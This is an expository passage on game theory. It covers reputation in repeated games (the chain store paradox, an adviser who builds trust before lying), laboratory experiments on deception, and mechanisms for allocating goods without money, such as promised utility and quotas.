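By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, the reputation after a fight equals the reputation before it divided by the total chance of a fight. For a fight to raise the reputation from 30% to 50%, the chance of a fight must be 60%, which is enough to keep the owner of the second-last town out. With a reputation of 20%, the chance would be only 40%, and the owner would enter. The dividing line is a reputation of 25%. One town earlier, a fight has to raise the reputation to 25%, and the same calculation gives a dividing line of 12.5%.

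Kreps and Wilson write b for the chance of a fight that makes an owner indifferent between entering and staying out. With these payoffs, b is ½. When n towns are left, including the present one, the owner stays out if the chain store's reputation exceeds bⁿ.

| Towns left | Reputation needed to keep the owner out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
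| 20 | about 1 in a million |

A store that starts with a reputation of 1 in 1,000 is above the line as long as at least ten towns are left, so the first 11 of the 20 owners stay out. Because nobody has tested the store by then, its reputation is still 1 in 1,000 when the 12th owner enters with nine towns left.

Suppose 1,000 such stores each face an entrant in the 12th town. The single tough one fights, and in equilibrium so do about 255 of the 999 ordinary ones. An owner who sees a fight knows the store is one of those 256, so its reputation rises to 1 in 256. Further fights raise it again, but once the store shares a market, everybody knows that it is ordinary and all the remaining owners enter. On average, an ordinary store earns 5 in each of the first 11 towns and 2 in each of the last nine, for a total of 73 instead of the 40 it would earn under Selten's argument.

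The store must also care enough about later towns. Fighting lowers its payoff by 2 now, and each later town that the fight protects adds 3. With a discount factor below 0.4, even an endless series of protected towns would not make up for one fight. An ordinary store then shares at the first entry, and its reputation helps only if it starts above 50%.

Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same conclusion by making the owners unsure about something different. In their model an ordinary store definitely loses by fighting, but the owners allow a small chance that the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Milgrom and Roberts also give each firm a privately known payoff, so the store doesn't need to choose at random. Each store makes a definite choice, and the owners are unsure of it only because they don't know the store's costs.

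The store can deter entry even if no owner doubts its type. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that all the owners might know the store is ordinary without being sure that the others know it. The store may then fight early on to deter owners who might still be in doubt, and an owner who foresees this stays out.

### One stubborn crew in a hundred

Also in 1982, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. They supposed a small chance that one player can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) summarizes the model by saying that a few players really are of this type, and that they matter because many others imitate them.

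A slightly simpler stubborn type shows how the argument works for the fishing crews. Each crew earns 3 if both are honest and 1 if both lie. If only one lies, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose there is a 1% chance that crew A can only play the grim trigger strategy and a 99% chance that it is ordinary. Both crews know that crew B is ordinary.

If B is the first to lie, both crews lie on every later evening. A stubborn crew does so by nature, and backward induction leads an ordinary one to do the same. With T evenings left, B can therefore earn at most 5 + (T − 1), or T + 4, by lying tonight. If B instead stays honest until A lies, it earns 3T from a stubborn crew. An ordinary crew could cheat it at once, leaving it with 0 on one evening and 1 on each of the others. The expected total is at least

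0.01 × 3T + 0.99 × (T − 1) = 1.02T − 0.99,

and this is more than T + 4 whenever at least 250 evenings are left.

An ordinary crew A can work this out too. If B is sure to be honest tomorrow, A earns 3 + 5 + (T − 2), or T + 6, by waiting a day to cheat, instead of T + 4 by cheating today. So both crews are honest until 250 evenings remain. In a season of 3,000 evenings they are honest for at least the first 2,750, and lengthening the season adds only honest evenings. The estimate is crude, and the lying may start much later, but it applies to every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game. In the endless game without doubts, by contrast, permanent honesty is one equilibrium among many.

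### Reputation in games without a last round

In an endless chain store game without doubts, the store can deter everybody, but there is also an equilibrium in which every owner enters and the store always shares. The 1-in-1,000 doubt eliminates that bad equilibrium if the store is patient. An owner enters only if the chance of a fight is at most ½, so by Bayes' rule a fight at least doubles the reputation. Nine doublings take it from 0.1% to 51.2%, and then nobody enters. An ordinary store that always fights will therefore have at most nine price wars, however long the game lasts. At worst, all nine come at the beginning, and its discounted average payoff is 5δ⁹. That is about 4.57 if its discount factor is 0.99 and 4.96 if it is 0.999, compared with 2 from always sharing.

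Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a general theorem of this kind for a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. Suppose the opponents give some positive probability to a type that always takes the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to. Then the player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the payoff from commitment as the player becomes more patient. In games where the players move in turn, the bound needs adjusting, because opponents may never see the moves that would distinguish two strategies. This doesn't hurt the chain store, because it does well when no competitor enters its market.

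The guarantee is generally weaker if the opponent is long-lived too, because such an opponent may have plans and a reputation of its own. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a bound for this case. Kreps and Wilson analyze a store that faces a single rival who can enter repeatedly and who might be of a type that gains from entering even during a price war. Each side then pretends to be tough and loses money while trying to outlast the other. If each rival instead plays only once, and all the rivals are of the same unknown type, the first one nearly always reveals that type truthfully by staying out if it is weak, because it has no later rounds in which to benefit from pretending.

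The chain store's reputation is powerful partly because it is fragile, as Kreps and Wilson admit. Everyone sees the store's choices, and sharing a market once destroys the reputation. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study the case where others see only a noisy signal of the player's actions.

Their example can be told as a story about a restaurant that can cook carefully or carelessly. Customers choose between the full menu and a sandwich, and prefer the full menu if they think careful cooking is more likely than not. The restaurant earns 2 from a careful full menu and 3 from a careless one. Suppose a meal turns out well nine times in ten if the cook is careful and one time in ten if not, and customers see only how the meals turned out. If customers are certain the restaurant is an ordinary one, it can average at most 1.875 in equilibrium,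 even if it is very patient. If they think it might be a type that is always careful, a patient ordinary restaurant can expect an average close to 2.

But this reputation does not last. Suppose customers are 99% sure the restaurant is the careful type, and expect an ordinary one to be careful 95% of the time. After a bad meal they are still 98.6% sure. One careless evening barely hurts an ordinary restaurant's reputation, so it will sometimes be careless. But 14% of its meals turn out badly, compared with 10% at a careful restaurant, and customers eventually work out that it is ordinary. Cripps and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium, unless the careful type's behavior is already part of an equilibrium of the single-round game.

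The two theorems are compatible because the payoff bound concerns the player's expected average payoff as seen from the first round, while the later result concerns how much of the reputation is left after a very long time. Cripps and colleagues suggest that for reputations to last, something has to keep renewing the doubt, such as the possibility that a restaurant might change hands without notice.

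### The adviser who may be an enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applies this reasoning to truth-telling. A person has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser earns credibility only by consistently giving accurate advice, and at some point may benefit from using that credibility to deceive.

Ettinger and Jehiel later used a version of this game in the laboratory, and their payoffs make the trade-off easy to calculate. In each period the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees it and reports it, truthfully or not. The listener then picks any number between 0 and 1, loses the square of the distance between that number and the state, and then learns the state. A loyal adviser always reports truthfully, while an enemy adviser earns whatever the listener loses.

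A listener who thinks a message is false with probability d does best to choose a number at distance d from it. The enemy then gets (1 − d)² from lying and d² from telling the truth. After the enemy lies, the listener ignores later messages and chooses ½, which gives the enemy ¼ in every remaining period.

Suppose two messages remain, the last counts W times as much as the first, and the listener is 80% sure that the adviser is loyal. If the listener expects the truth now, an enemy adviser who lies earns 1 now and W/4 later. Telling the truth earns nothing now but keeps the reputation at 80%. The enemy will then lie in the last message, when the listener sees a 20% chance of a lie, and earn 0.8² × W, or 0.64W. The enemy thus gives up 1 now for an extra 0.39W later, so it tells the truth first if the last message is at least about 2.6 times as important. If the two messages are equally important,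 the enemy lies in the first one about 83% of the time.

The enemy is not reliably honest in the last message in any equilibrium. If the reputation is above 50%, the enemy always lies. If it is lower, the enemy lies just often enough to make the message worthless. An enemy tells the truth early so that the listener will believe a later lie, either in the last message or in an earlier one with high stakes. Accurate advice on small matters may therefore precede a false answer on a large one.

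Levine and Fudenberg's theorem does not protect the listener here. The chain store wants the owners to fear it forever, so it gains from acting tough for as long as it can. The enemy earns money only when the listener is wrong, so it wants the listener to trust it for a while but would earn nothing by committing to always tell the truth. Reputation can support lasting honesty only if the adviser profits from being believed, like a doctor whose patients keep coming back because the diagnoses are right.

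Fines for inconsistent reports can move the strongest temptation to lie from the last round to the first. In Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, a household with solar panels reports its total electricity use to a utility that can see only part of it. The household pays for the use it reports, plus a penalty proportional to any change from its previous report. After a truthful report, understating use by one unit saves a payment of 1 but adds a fine equal to the penalty rate, so a rate above 1 deters the lie even in the last round. The household is most tempted to lie in its first report, because it has no earlier report to contradict. A longer game lowers the penalty rate needed to prevent that lie. If the meter reveals the true use half the time, and that use never changes, the rate has to be 3 in a game of two rounds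 but only about 2 in a game of ten.

### Lies in the laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, had pairs of participants play the adviser game for 20 periods, with the fifth period counting five times as much as any other. One adviser in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned money for misleading the listener. They had to lie in about half the periods but could choose which ones, and the listeners knew the 50% rate.

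About 27% of the advisers told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period. Advisers who lied at random half the time would produce this pattern about 3% of the time (1 in 32). In equilibrium, the share of advisers who use this tactic cannot exceed the share who are always truthful. If it did, listeners would do better to bet against the fifth message. The tactic should also earn no more than lying at other times. In the experiment, its share exceeded the 20% of truthful computers, and it earned more because listeners trusted advisers with a record of honesty too much. In theory, doubling the weight of the key period or halving the number of computers should have changed how often people used the tactic, but neither had much effect.

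Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that about three quarters of the participants reason coarsely. A coarse listener assumes that a human adviser lies half the time in every period, whatever the stakes. If this listener starts with a 20% estimate that the adviser is a computer, four truthful messages raise the estimate to 80%, and the listener then sees only a 10% chance that the fifth message is false. The listener overlooks that a human adviser has good reason to save the lie for the fifth period.

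In one version the game stopped right after the key period, and the share of advisers who used the tactic fell to 5%, although the equilibrium share is the same in both versions. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may be less inclined to expect others to trust them naively when the key message is also the last. The drop is hard to explain by the simpler idea that people save their lies for the most valuable moment, since that moment was the same in both versions.

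Listeners in this game always find out whether they were lied to. In Tergiman and Villeval (2021), *The Way People Lie in Markets*, they often do not. A project manager receives three cards, each with a 50% chance of carrying a star, and tells an investor how many stars there are. The investor decides whether to invest, and then both see one of the three cards, drawn at random. A star on that card means that the investment succeeds. The manager can therefore choose how risky a lie to tell:

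| Lie | Chance that the drawn card exposes it |
|---|---|
| Announcing three stars with none | Certain |
| Announcing three stars with one | Two in three |
| Announcing three stars with two | One in three |
| Announcing two stars with one or none | None |

More than 92% of participants lied at least once. When managers met a new investor in every period, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that the card could expose. In fixed pairs, investors often refused to invest again with a manager they had caught. The two riskiest kinds of lie almost disappeared there, and the third became less common. Tergiman and Villeval found no discernible effect on deniable lies, which nobody could prove, so these made up a larger share of the lies told.

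An investor could still detect deniable lies statistically. The card shows a star two times in three after an honest announcement of two stars. If a manager announces two stars whenever there are two or fewer, the card shows a star only three times in seven. But telling these rates apart takes many rounds, and a short relationship may end first. As with the restaurant, noise makes it harder to catch someone who cheats a little.

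Reputation did reduce lying in an experiment in *Understanding Dishonest Behavior* (Hu, 2022), where senders lied substantially less to a fixed partner than to a series of strangers. Senders saw the roll of a digital die and earned more the higher the number they reported. The receiver had a 75% chance of a prize if the report was true and a 25% chance if it was false. The receiver could not reduce the sender's earnings, so fear of losing business cannot explain the result. Senders more likely cared about their partner's opinion of them. When receivers could send a message of praise or blame, the difference between partners and strangers shrank. Honest senders whom the receiver wrongly called liars were then three times as likely to lie as those who received deserved praise.

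### Is the stubborn type a fair assumption?

All the models in this section depend on a type that the modeler chooses. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice of the small doubt could produce any result, and noted that game theory gives no help in choosing it. Fudenberg and Maskin confirmed much of this suspicion in 1986. They showed that for any feasible outcome above the minimax payoffs, some low-probability type makes that outcome approximately an equilibrium of a long enough finite game. For example, the crews will be honest if they suspect each other of insisting on honesty, but they may take turns lying if they suspect each other of insisting on that instead.

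The main reply is that removing the doubt takes an even stronger assumption. Selten's argument requires common knowledge that the store is ordinary, a condition few real competitors could meet. Trockel accepts this reply for the study of actual markets but not for the puzzle itself, because Selten specified that everybody is fully informed. Trockel instead has the store secretly decide how it would respond to entry before it learns whether the owner has entered. The owner must then form a belief about a decision the store has already made, and deterrence can be an equilibrium without any tough type. It is debatable whether this is still Selten's game, because in the original the store decides only after it sees an entry.

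In 1981, Rosenthal proposed dropping equilibrium for such games. Each player would instead assign probabilities to every later move and choose the best response. Kreps and Wilson object that this requires arbitrary assumptions about behavior, but they concede that their own approach requires arbitrary assumptions about information.

Another complaint is that the stubborn types are not really players with preferences. A store that always fights may simply have different profits, but tit-for-tat is harder to explain with payoffs. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that one could give such a player a payoff of 1 for following tit-for-tat and 0 otherwise, but that this payoff cannot be written as a sum of ordinary payoffs from each round. They prove that any finitely repeated game with stubborn types is strategically equivalent to one in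 which players are merely uncertain about each other's payoffs in the single-round game. This answers the complaint that the types are unnatural, but a modeler can still produce just as many results by choosing among them.

Levine and Fudenberg's theorem does reduce that number. It requires only that opponents give some probability to the one type that the patient player would most like to resemble, and the bound then holds in every equilibrium. Adding other types does not remove the guarantee. The theorem is therefore much harder to dismiss as a device than the finite-game constructions are, but it covers only a patient player whose opponents are short-lived.

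The assumed honest type tells the truth even when a lie would be very profitable, and such people seem uncommon in these experiments. Fewer than 8% of Tergiman and Villeval's participants never lied, and when Ettinger and Jehiel let advisers lie as often as they liked, very few always told the truth. Both experiments made lying profitable, though, and earlier studies of single-round advice found more honesty than theory predicts. A small share of honest people can still be enough, as it was with the crews' 1%, if the game is long and both sides benefit from being honest.

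## One good given out every round without money

When the fishing crews knew when their dealings would end, they needed some doubt about each other to stay honest. The director who shares out a microscope doesn't need that doubt, because she decides who gets the microscope on the last day and can make her choice depend on earlier claims.

### Two days and some coins

Suppose two teams know they will share the microscope for exactly two days. Its value to each team on each day is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and these values are independent across teams and days. A team learns its value for each day only on that day.

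The following rule is invented for illustration and is simple enough to solve by hand. On the first day, each team says "high" or "low". If only one says "high", that team gets the microscope that day and the other gets it the next day. If both say the same thing, the director tosses a coin on each of the two days to decide who gets it.

Tomorrow's microscope is worth ½ on average, so an even chance of it is worth ¼. A team whose value today is v can therefore expect these totals:

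| | Other team says "high" | Other team says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Says "high" | v/2 + ¼ | v |
| Says "low" | ½ | v/2 + ¼ |

Saying "high" raises a team's chance of getting today's microscope by one half and lowers its chance of getting tomorrow's by the same amount. In both columns, "high" is therefore better by v/2 − ¼, so each team does best to say "high" exactly when its value exceeds ½, whatever it expects the other to say.

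With probability ¾, at least one team has a high value, and the winner's value then averages ¾. Otherwise it averages ¼. The first day therefore yields ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = 0.625 on average. The second day yields only 0.5, because the director learns nothing about that day's values. The average over the two days is 0.5625, compared with 0.5 with only one day and 0.667 at the first-best.

Asking for claims on the second and last day would not help, since both teams would claim as much as they could. But who gets the good that day can depend on what the teams claimed on the first day, which gives them a reason to be honest then.

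Honesty doesn't unravel here as it did between the crews, because the director can still use the last day to reward or punish a team. She also has no reason to break her word, because both teams' values for that day average ½ and she cannot tell which is higher.

### Promised utility

With more rounds, the planner could face an enormous number of possible histories. The promised-utility method, which economists developed for long-term contracts in the 1980s, replaces the history with one number per person, the continuation value that the planner has promised them and keeps track of.

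In each round, the planner decides who gets the good and what each person's new promise will be for each possible set of reports. Each person's expected payoff today and new promise must together be worth their old promise. Honest reporting must be each person's best choice, and the planner must be able to keep every new promise through future allocations alone.

Suppose the two teams have three days, and the director wants the first day to be fully efficient. She asks for exact values and gives the microscope to the team with the higher report. She then allocates it by lottery on the other two days. If a team reported r and its rival reported s, the team's chance on each of those days is

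½ − (r² − s²)/2.

If the teams report 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the first team gets the microscope today and has a 30.5% chance of getting it on each later day, while its rival has a 69.5% chance. Having the microscope on both later days is worth 1 in total, so each team's chance equals its promised utility.

If its rival is honest, a team that reports r wins today with probability r, and its promised later payoff averages ⅔ − r²/2. A team with a true value of v therefore expects rv + ⅔ − r²/2, which is highest when r = v. Reporting v lowers its later payoffs by v²/2 on average, compared with reporting 0. This reduction replaces the payment it would make in a second-price auction against the same rival, which also averages v²/2 because the team would win with probability v and pay v/2 on average when it won.

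This scheme fails if only one day remains after the first. The promises would then average ¼, and a team that reported 1 would need a promise ⅓ below the average, which is negative. The director could charge the team the difference if money were allowed, but she cannot make a negative promise without it.

Even with three days, the scheme is wasteful. It yields ⅔ on the first day and ½ on each of the others, averaging 0.556, slightly worse than the two-day rule. The director needs a way to keep her promises without ignoring reports on the later days.

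### From three quarters of the optimum to nearly all of it

Guo, Conitzer and Reeves (2009), in *Competitive repeated allocation without payments*, used artificial payments to convert one-round mechanisms that need money into repeated mechanisms without it. Under certain restrictions on the discount factor, their mechanism for two claimants achieves at least 94% of the optimum with real payments if values are either high or low, and at least 85% for any distribution of values. Extended to any number of claimants, the mechanism achieves at least 75%.

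How much 75% improves on a lottery depends on the case. For two claimants with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coin flip already achieves 75%, since 0.5 is three quarters of 0.667. With ten such claimants, a lottery achieves only 55%. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* notes that the mechanism does not necessarily approach the first-best as people become more patient.

The mechanism in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* does approach it. The planner multiplies each person's report by a weight and gives the good to the person with the highest result. Someone who reports a high value is more likely to get the good this round but receives a lower promise, which reduces their weight and so their chance of getting the good later.

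Changing the weights slightly can reward one team and punish the other with little loss in total payoff. Suppose the director multiplies team A's reports by 0.9 for one day and leaves team B's alone. If both report honestly, A's expected payoff falls from 0.333 to 0.300 and B's rises from 0.333 to 0.365. The total falls by only 0.0017, because A loses the microscope only on days when B values it almost as much. With a weight of 0.95, A loses half as much, but the total falls by only a quarter as much. The director can therefore punish A by the same amount with a smaller loss in total payoff by spreading the punishment over many days.

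For two claimants, this makes the welfare gap shrink in proportion to 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, and no mechanism can make it shrink faster. For more claimants, the 2019 proof gives a much weaker bound. With three, the bound is a multiple of (1 − δ)^(1/7). If δ is 0.99, that is about 0.52, compared with 0.01 for two claimants, before multiplying by constants.

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of this mechanism, though there may be others. Quotas, which limit how often each person can make a given claim, have the advantage that all their equilibria approach the first-best, but their welfare gap shrinks no faster than √(1 − δ).

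### Why the gap depends on near-ties

Blanchard and Jaillet extend the analysis to any number of claimants and any bounded values that are independent across people and rounds. The folk theorem already implied that the gap disappears as people become more patient, but not how fast. The speed depends on how much value is lost when the planner changes a promise, and so on how often two people value the good about equally.

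The weighting example was a favorable case, because values spread smoothly over a range produce many near-ties. For an unfavorable case, suppose team A's value is 2 or 10 with equal chances and team B's is always 6. To punish A, the director has to give B the microscope on a day when A values it at 10, which wastes 4. To reward A, she has to give A the microscope on a day when A values it at only 2, which also wastes 4. Because there are no near-ties, spreading a punishment out doesn't reduce the total waste. She can only let rewards and punishments cancel. Over T rounds, random ups and downs typically leave an imbalance of about √T, so the total loss is of order √T and the average loss per round is of order 1/√T.

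In the original microscope example, each team's value was either 2 or 10. The values are equal on half of all days, and on those days the director can favor either team without lowering the total value. These ties fail to provide enough rewards or punishments only if one team has a very long run of high or low values. In an endless game with patient teams, the resulting loss is exponentially small.

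Blanchard and Jaillet prove these results geometrically. If one plots A's average payoff against B's for every possible allocation rule, assuming the planner could see all values, the upper edge of the resulting region is the efficient frontier. This frontier is a smooth curve when values are smooth, has a corner when values are discrete without ties, and is flat around the best point when there are enough ties.

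Their mechanism keeps the promises inside a ball that fits within this region. In an endless game, each report moves the promises by an amount of order 1 − δ. A sideways step of that size from the surface of a ball of radius r lands about (1 − δ)²/r outside it. To bring the promises back, the planner allocates today's good as if the promises were more generous by a small margin m, which reduces what she still owes by about (1 − δ) × m. The margin therefore has to be of order (1 − δ)/r.

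If the frontier is smooth, a ball of fixed size can touch it, and the gap is of order 1 − δ. At a corner, only a small ball gets close to the best point. For a ball of radius r, the gap is roughly r + (1 − δ)/r, which is smallest when r is √(1 − δ), so the gap is of order √(1 − δ). Where the frontier is flat, the proof joins pieces of larger and larger balls, and the necessary margin shrinks almost to zero.

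The table gives the size of the gap up to constant factors. In the last row, c is a positive constant that depends on the values.

| Values | No last round, discount factor δ | Known last round T |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded values | At most √(1 − δ) | At most 1/√T |
| Discrete, with someone who never ties for the highest value | √(1 − δ) | 1/√T |
| Smooth, with a density bounded above and below | 1 − δ | Between 1/T and ln T/T |
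| Everyone relevant sometimes ties for the highest value | At most (1 − δ) × e^(−c/√(1 − δ)) | Between 1/T and ln T/T |

Ignoring constants, with 10,000 rounds the gap is about 1 in 100 for discrete values without ties and between 1 and 10 in 10,000 for smooth values. The gap can also shrink at intermediate rates. For example, if there are two claimants and the chance that their values are within a small distance η of each other is of order η², the gap in the endless game is of order (1 − δ) to the power ¾.

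With more than two claimants, the achievable rate depends on which claimants can substitute for one another. For example, a planner can discipline one department of a hospital by giving its operating slots to another that needs them almost as much. She can achieve the fast rate of 1 − δ if she can divide the departments into groups of at least two, within which such substitutions link every department to every other, directly or through a chain. She cannot achieve it if some department's needs never come close enough to any other's.

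All this requires the planner to know the distributions of values, at least well enough to work out the frontier near its best point. The general guarantee of 1/√T requires only an estimate of what each person would receive on average under the first-best. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) considers a planner who doesn't know the distributions but can audit claims at a cost.

### What a known last round costs

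When the number of rounds is known, the planner always falls short of the first-best, because in the last round it can do no better than in a single-round game. If the single-round game falls short of the first-best by C, the average gap over T rounds is at least C/T. For two teams with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1/6. In the original microscope example, C is 2, so a game of 100 rounds has an average gap of at least 0.02.

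The exceptions are cases where a single round is already efficient. For example, one person may always have the highest value. Or team A may either have no use for the microscope or value it at more than 5, while team B never values it above 5. The director can then ask A whether it wants the microscope, and A has no reason to lie.

The gap can therefore be exponentially small only if the game has no last round. For example, if δ is 0.99 and the constants in the formula are 1, the gap in the endless game is about 0.0000005. The planner can achieve everything in an endless game with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T that she can achieve in T rounds, but the reverse is not true. Blanchard and Jaillet believe theirs is the first example of an exponential difference between the two settings in allocation without money.

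For smooth or discrete values without ties, the known end makes little difference to the rate, and the loss still comes mainly from the last rounds. With one round left, the planner can promise nothing better than a lottery. With t rounds left and smooth values, she can keep the promises about 1/t from the efficient frontier, so she allocates almost efficiently for most of a long game.

Blanchard and Jaillet prove that in the simplest smooth case, with two claimants and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap is at least of order 1/T and at most of order ln T/T. They conjecture that it is of order ln T/T, which for 1,000 rounds is about seven times 1/T.

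A rough calculation suggests where the logarithm comes from. Each day's reports change the promises by a typical amount, and the planner spreads that change over the n days that remain. Halving a punishment cuts the loss it causes by more than half, so the total loss from one day's reports is proportional to 1/n. Summed over the game, these losses are proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T, which is close to ln T. In the endless game the future never gets shorter, so the logarithm does not arise. If the conjecture is right, a known end increases the loss needed to keep reports honest throughout the game, in addition to ruling out honesty in the last round.

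The conjecture still appears to be open. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, reaches the same upper bound with a simpler rule, under which people bid artificial credits and the highest bidder gets the good. With equal budgets and uniform values, each of two claimants can secure an average of ⅓ per round, less a total loss of order ln T over T rounds, whatever the other does. The first-best is ⅔ per round for the two together, so every equilibrium comes within order ln T/T of it. Proving the conjecture would require showing that no other mechanism can do better, which this result does not show.

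### Without a last round, efficiency can still run out

Even in an endless game, getting honest reports requires some sacrifice. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) studies a planner who decides in each round whether to supply a costly good to a single person. In one application, a hospital patient can call a nurse. The patient always likes a visit, but a visit is worth the nurse's time only if the need is urgent, and only the patient knows whether it is.

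In their two-round example, a visit costs the hospital 2.25 and is worth 3 to the patient if the need is urgent and 1 if it is not. Today's need is equally likely to be urgent or not. Suppose first that tomorrow's need is independent of today's, so a visit tomorrow is worth 2 on average. If the hospital allows one visit over the two days, the patient uses it today if the need is urgent and otherwise saves it for tomorrow. The hospital's expected gain, the value of visits minus their cost, is then 0.25.

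The hospital can do better by offering today's visit and, if the patient declines it, supplying tomorrow's with probability ½. A patient with no urgent need is then indifferent between a visit worth 1 today and an even chance of one worth 2 tomorrow, and so willing to wait. The expected gain rises to 0.3125. Tomorrow's visit still costs more than it is worth on average, but the chance of receiving it makes the patient willing to report today's need honestly.

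Guo and Hörner work out the exact optimum for the endless version. The patient is entitled to a number of visits in a row, without having to justify them. Declining a visit adds enough later visits to make a patient without an urgent need indifferent between calling the nurse and waiting. At first, the patient calls only when the need is urgent, so every decision is efficient. Eventually the entitlement either falls to zero, and the nurse never comes again, or becomes infinite, and the nurse always comes. Guo and Hörner call the first patient terminated and the second tenured.

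With the same payoffs, independent needs and a discount factor of 0.9, visits in every round are worth a total of 20 to the patient, and visits only when the need is urgent are worth 15. If the current promise is 15, calling the nurse changes it to (15 − 2)/0.9, or about 14.4, and not calling changes it to (15 − 1)/0.9, or about 15.6. A patient without an urgent need expects 14 either way, while one with an urgent need expects 16 from calling and 14 from waiting, so neither gains by lying.

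But efficient visits forever are worth exactly 15, so now that the promise has moved away from 15, the hospital can keep it only by making some inefficient decisions later. Dividing by 0.9 in every round also magnifies the distance from 15. A promise of 10 becomes 8.9 or 10, so it never rises, while a promise of 18 becomes 17.8 or 18.9 and rises on average. The promise eventually gets stuck at 0 or 20, where the patient's reports make no difference.

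This is consistent with the finding that the gap disappears with patience. The cost of supplying the good plays the same role as team B's constant value of 6, and Blanchard and Jaillet note that their results also cover planners who value the good themselves. When the discount factor is closer to 1, each step away from the efficient promise is magnified less, so the inefficient phase starts later and counts for less in the discounted average.

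Their simulations show a similar drift with two competing claimants and a discount factor of 0.99. With a tight margin, the promises stay near the efficient frontier for about the first 500 rounds and then move toward allocations that ignore reports. A payoff 500 rounds away has a weight of less than 1%, so the loss barely lowers the discounted average. A hospital that cared equally about patients in every year would have more reason to worry about this loss.

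In the same model with payments, efficiency improves over time. Without payments, the planner has to use future allocations instead, and she leaves the inefficient allocations until late because the patient doesn't yet know which future needs will be urgent.

Honesty is harder to induce when needs persist, because a patient with no urgent need today expects less from a visit tomorrow. In the two-round example, suppose tomorrow's need is the same as today's with probability 0.8. Tomorrow's visit is then worth 1.4 on average to a patient who declines today's, so the hospital has to provide it with a probability of about 71%. The hospital's expected gain falls to 0.07, and a simple allowance of one visit would give it an expected loss. If the probability that the need stays the same exceeds 6/7, the hospital does best to offer no visits.

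## Quotas and statistical tests on what people report

A director who uses promised utility has to keep an account for each team and recalculate it after every report. A quota is much easier to run. The director decides in advance how many times each team may say it badly needs the microscope, and then treats every claim as true.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed how widely this works. In their first example, two people vote between two options. Each person prefers one option, either mildly or strongly, and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. When they disagree, the one who cares more should win. But there is no penalty for exaggerating, so people with a mild preference will also say it is strong. When Engelmann and Grimm (2012), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*,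 set up a voting game to test Jackson and Sonnenschein's remedy, participants who were randomly matched with partners overwhelmingly exaggerated.

The remedy is to link several votes. If there are two issues and each person may say "strongly" on only one, they are in effect reporting which issue they care about more, and they have no reason to lie about that. With many issues, each person must report each of the four preferences on a quarter of the issues, because the four are equally likely. Falsely saying "strongly" on one issue then leaves one fewer "strongly" for the issues where it is true.

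Jackson and Sonnenschein require the target rule to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, judged before people learn their preferences. Under an efficient rule, a voter cannot gain by swapping reports, saying "strongly" where they care mildly and "mildly" where they care strongly. The other voter would face the same mix of reports as before and lose nothing, so if the swap helped the first voter, the rule was not efficient.

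They prove that there are equilibria in which people report as truthfully as the quota permits, and that the outcomes of these equilibria approach the target as the number of linked problems grows. With many problems, anyone who reports this way gets nearly the target payoff whatever the others do, so payoffs in every equilibrium must also approach the target. The folk theorems did not guarantee this for the fishing crews, because lying every evening was also an equilibrium.

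With three or more people, a group might coordinate its reports. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism checks whether a group's reports are statistically independent of everyone else's and replaces reports that fail this check with random ones.

### When people know all their values at once

An instructor who grades on a mandatory curve knows how every student performed before assigning any grades. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, work out how well a quota performs in cases like this when the number of decisions is limited.

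Some errors are unavoidable. If the curve allows ten A grades and twelve students deserve one, two must get something else. With only two possible grades, no further errors follow, but with more grades one error can lead to others. Suppose a team must report one low, one middle and one high value, and its true values are low, low and middle. It could meet the quota with one lie, by reporting one of the low values as high. But it would rather report the middle value as high and a low value as middle, so it lies twice. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a cascade of lies. With m possible values, a cascade can multiply the unavoidable error by as much as m − 1.

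For one person making K decisions, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

A doctor who must prescribe three drugs in fixed proportions to 200 patients will give the wrong drug to at most 10% of them on average. A more complicated mechanism without payments could not lower this bound by much.

Jackson and Sonnenschein's 2007 article gave too tight a bound on the number of lies. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), loosened it. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of problems grows, so the main theorem holds.

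The designer also has to know the true odds. If the quota underestimates the need for one of the three drugs by one percentage point, up to 2% of patients may get the wrong drug, however many patients there are. A more flexible quota, such as "between 45% and 55%", doesn't solve the problem, because people will misreport just enough to reach the end of the range they prefer. If the designer instead estimates the odds from a trial period, people can distort their reports then to get a better quota later. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no mechanism without payments avoids this difficulty, except where people would be honest anyway. With payments, the designer can post a price and let people buy as often as they need.

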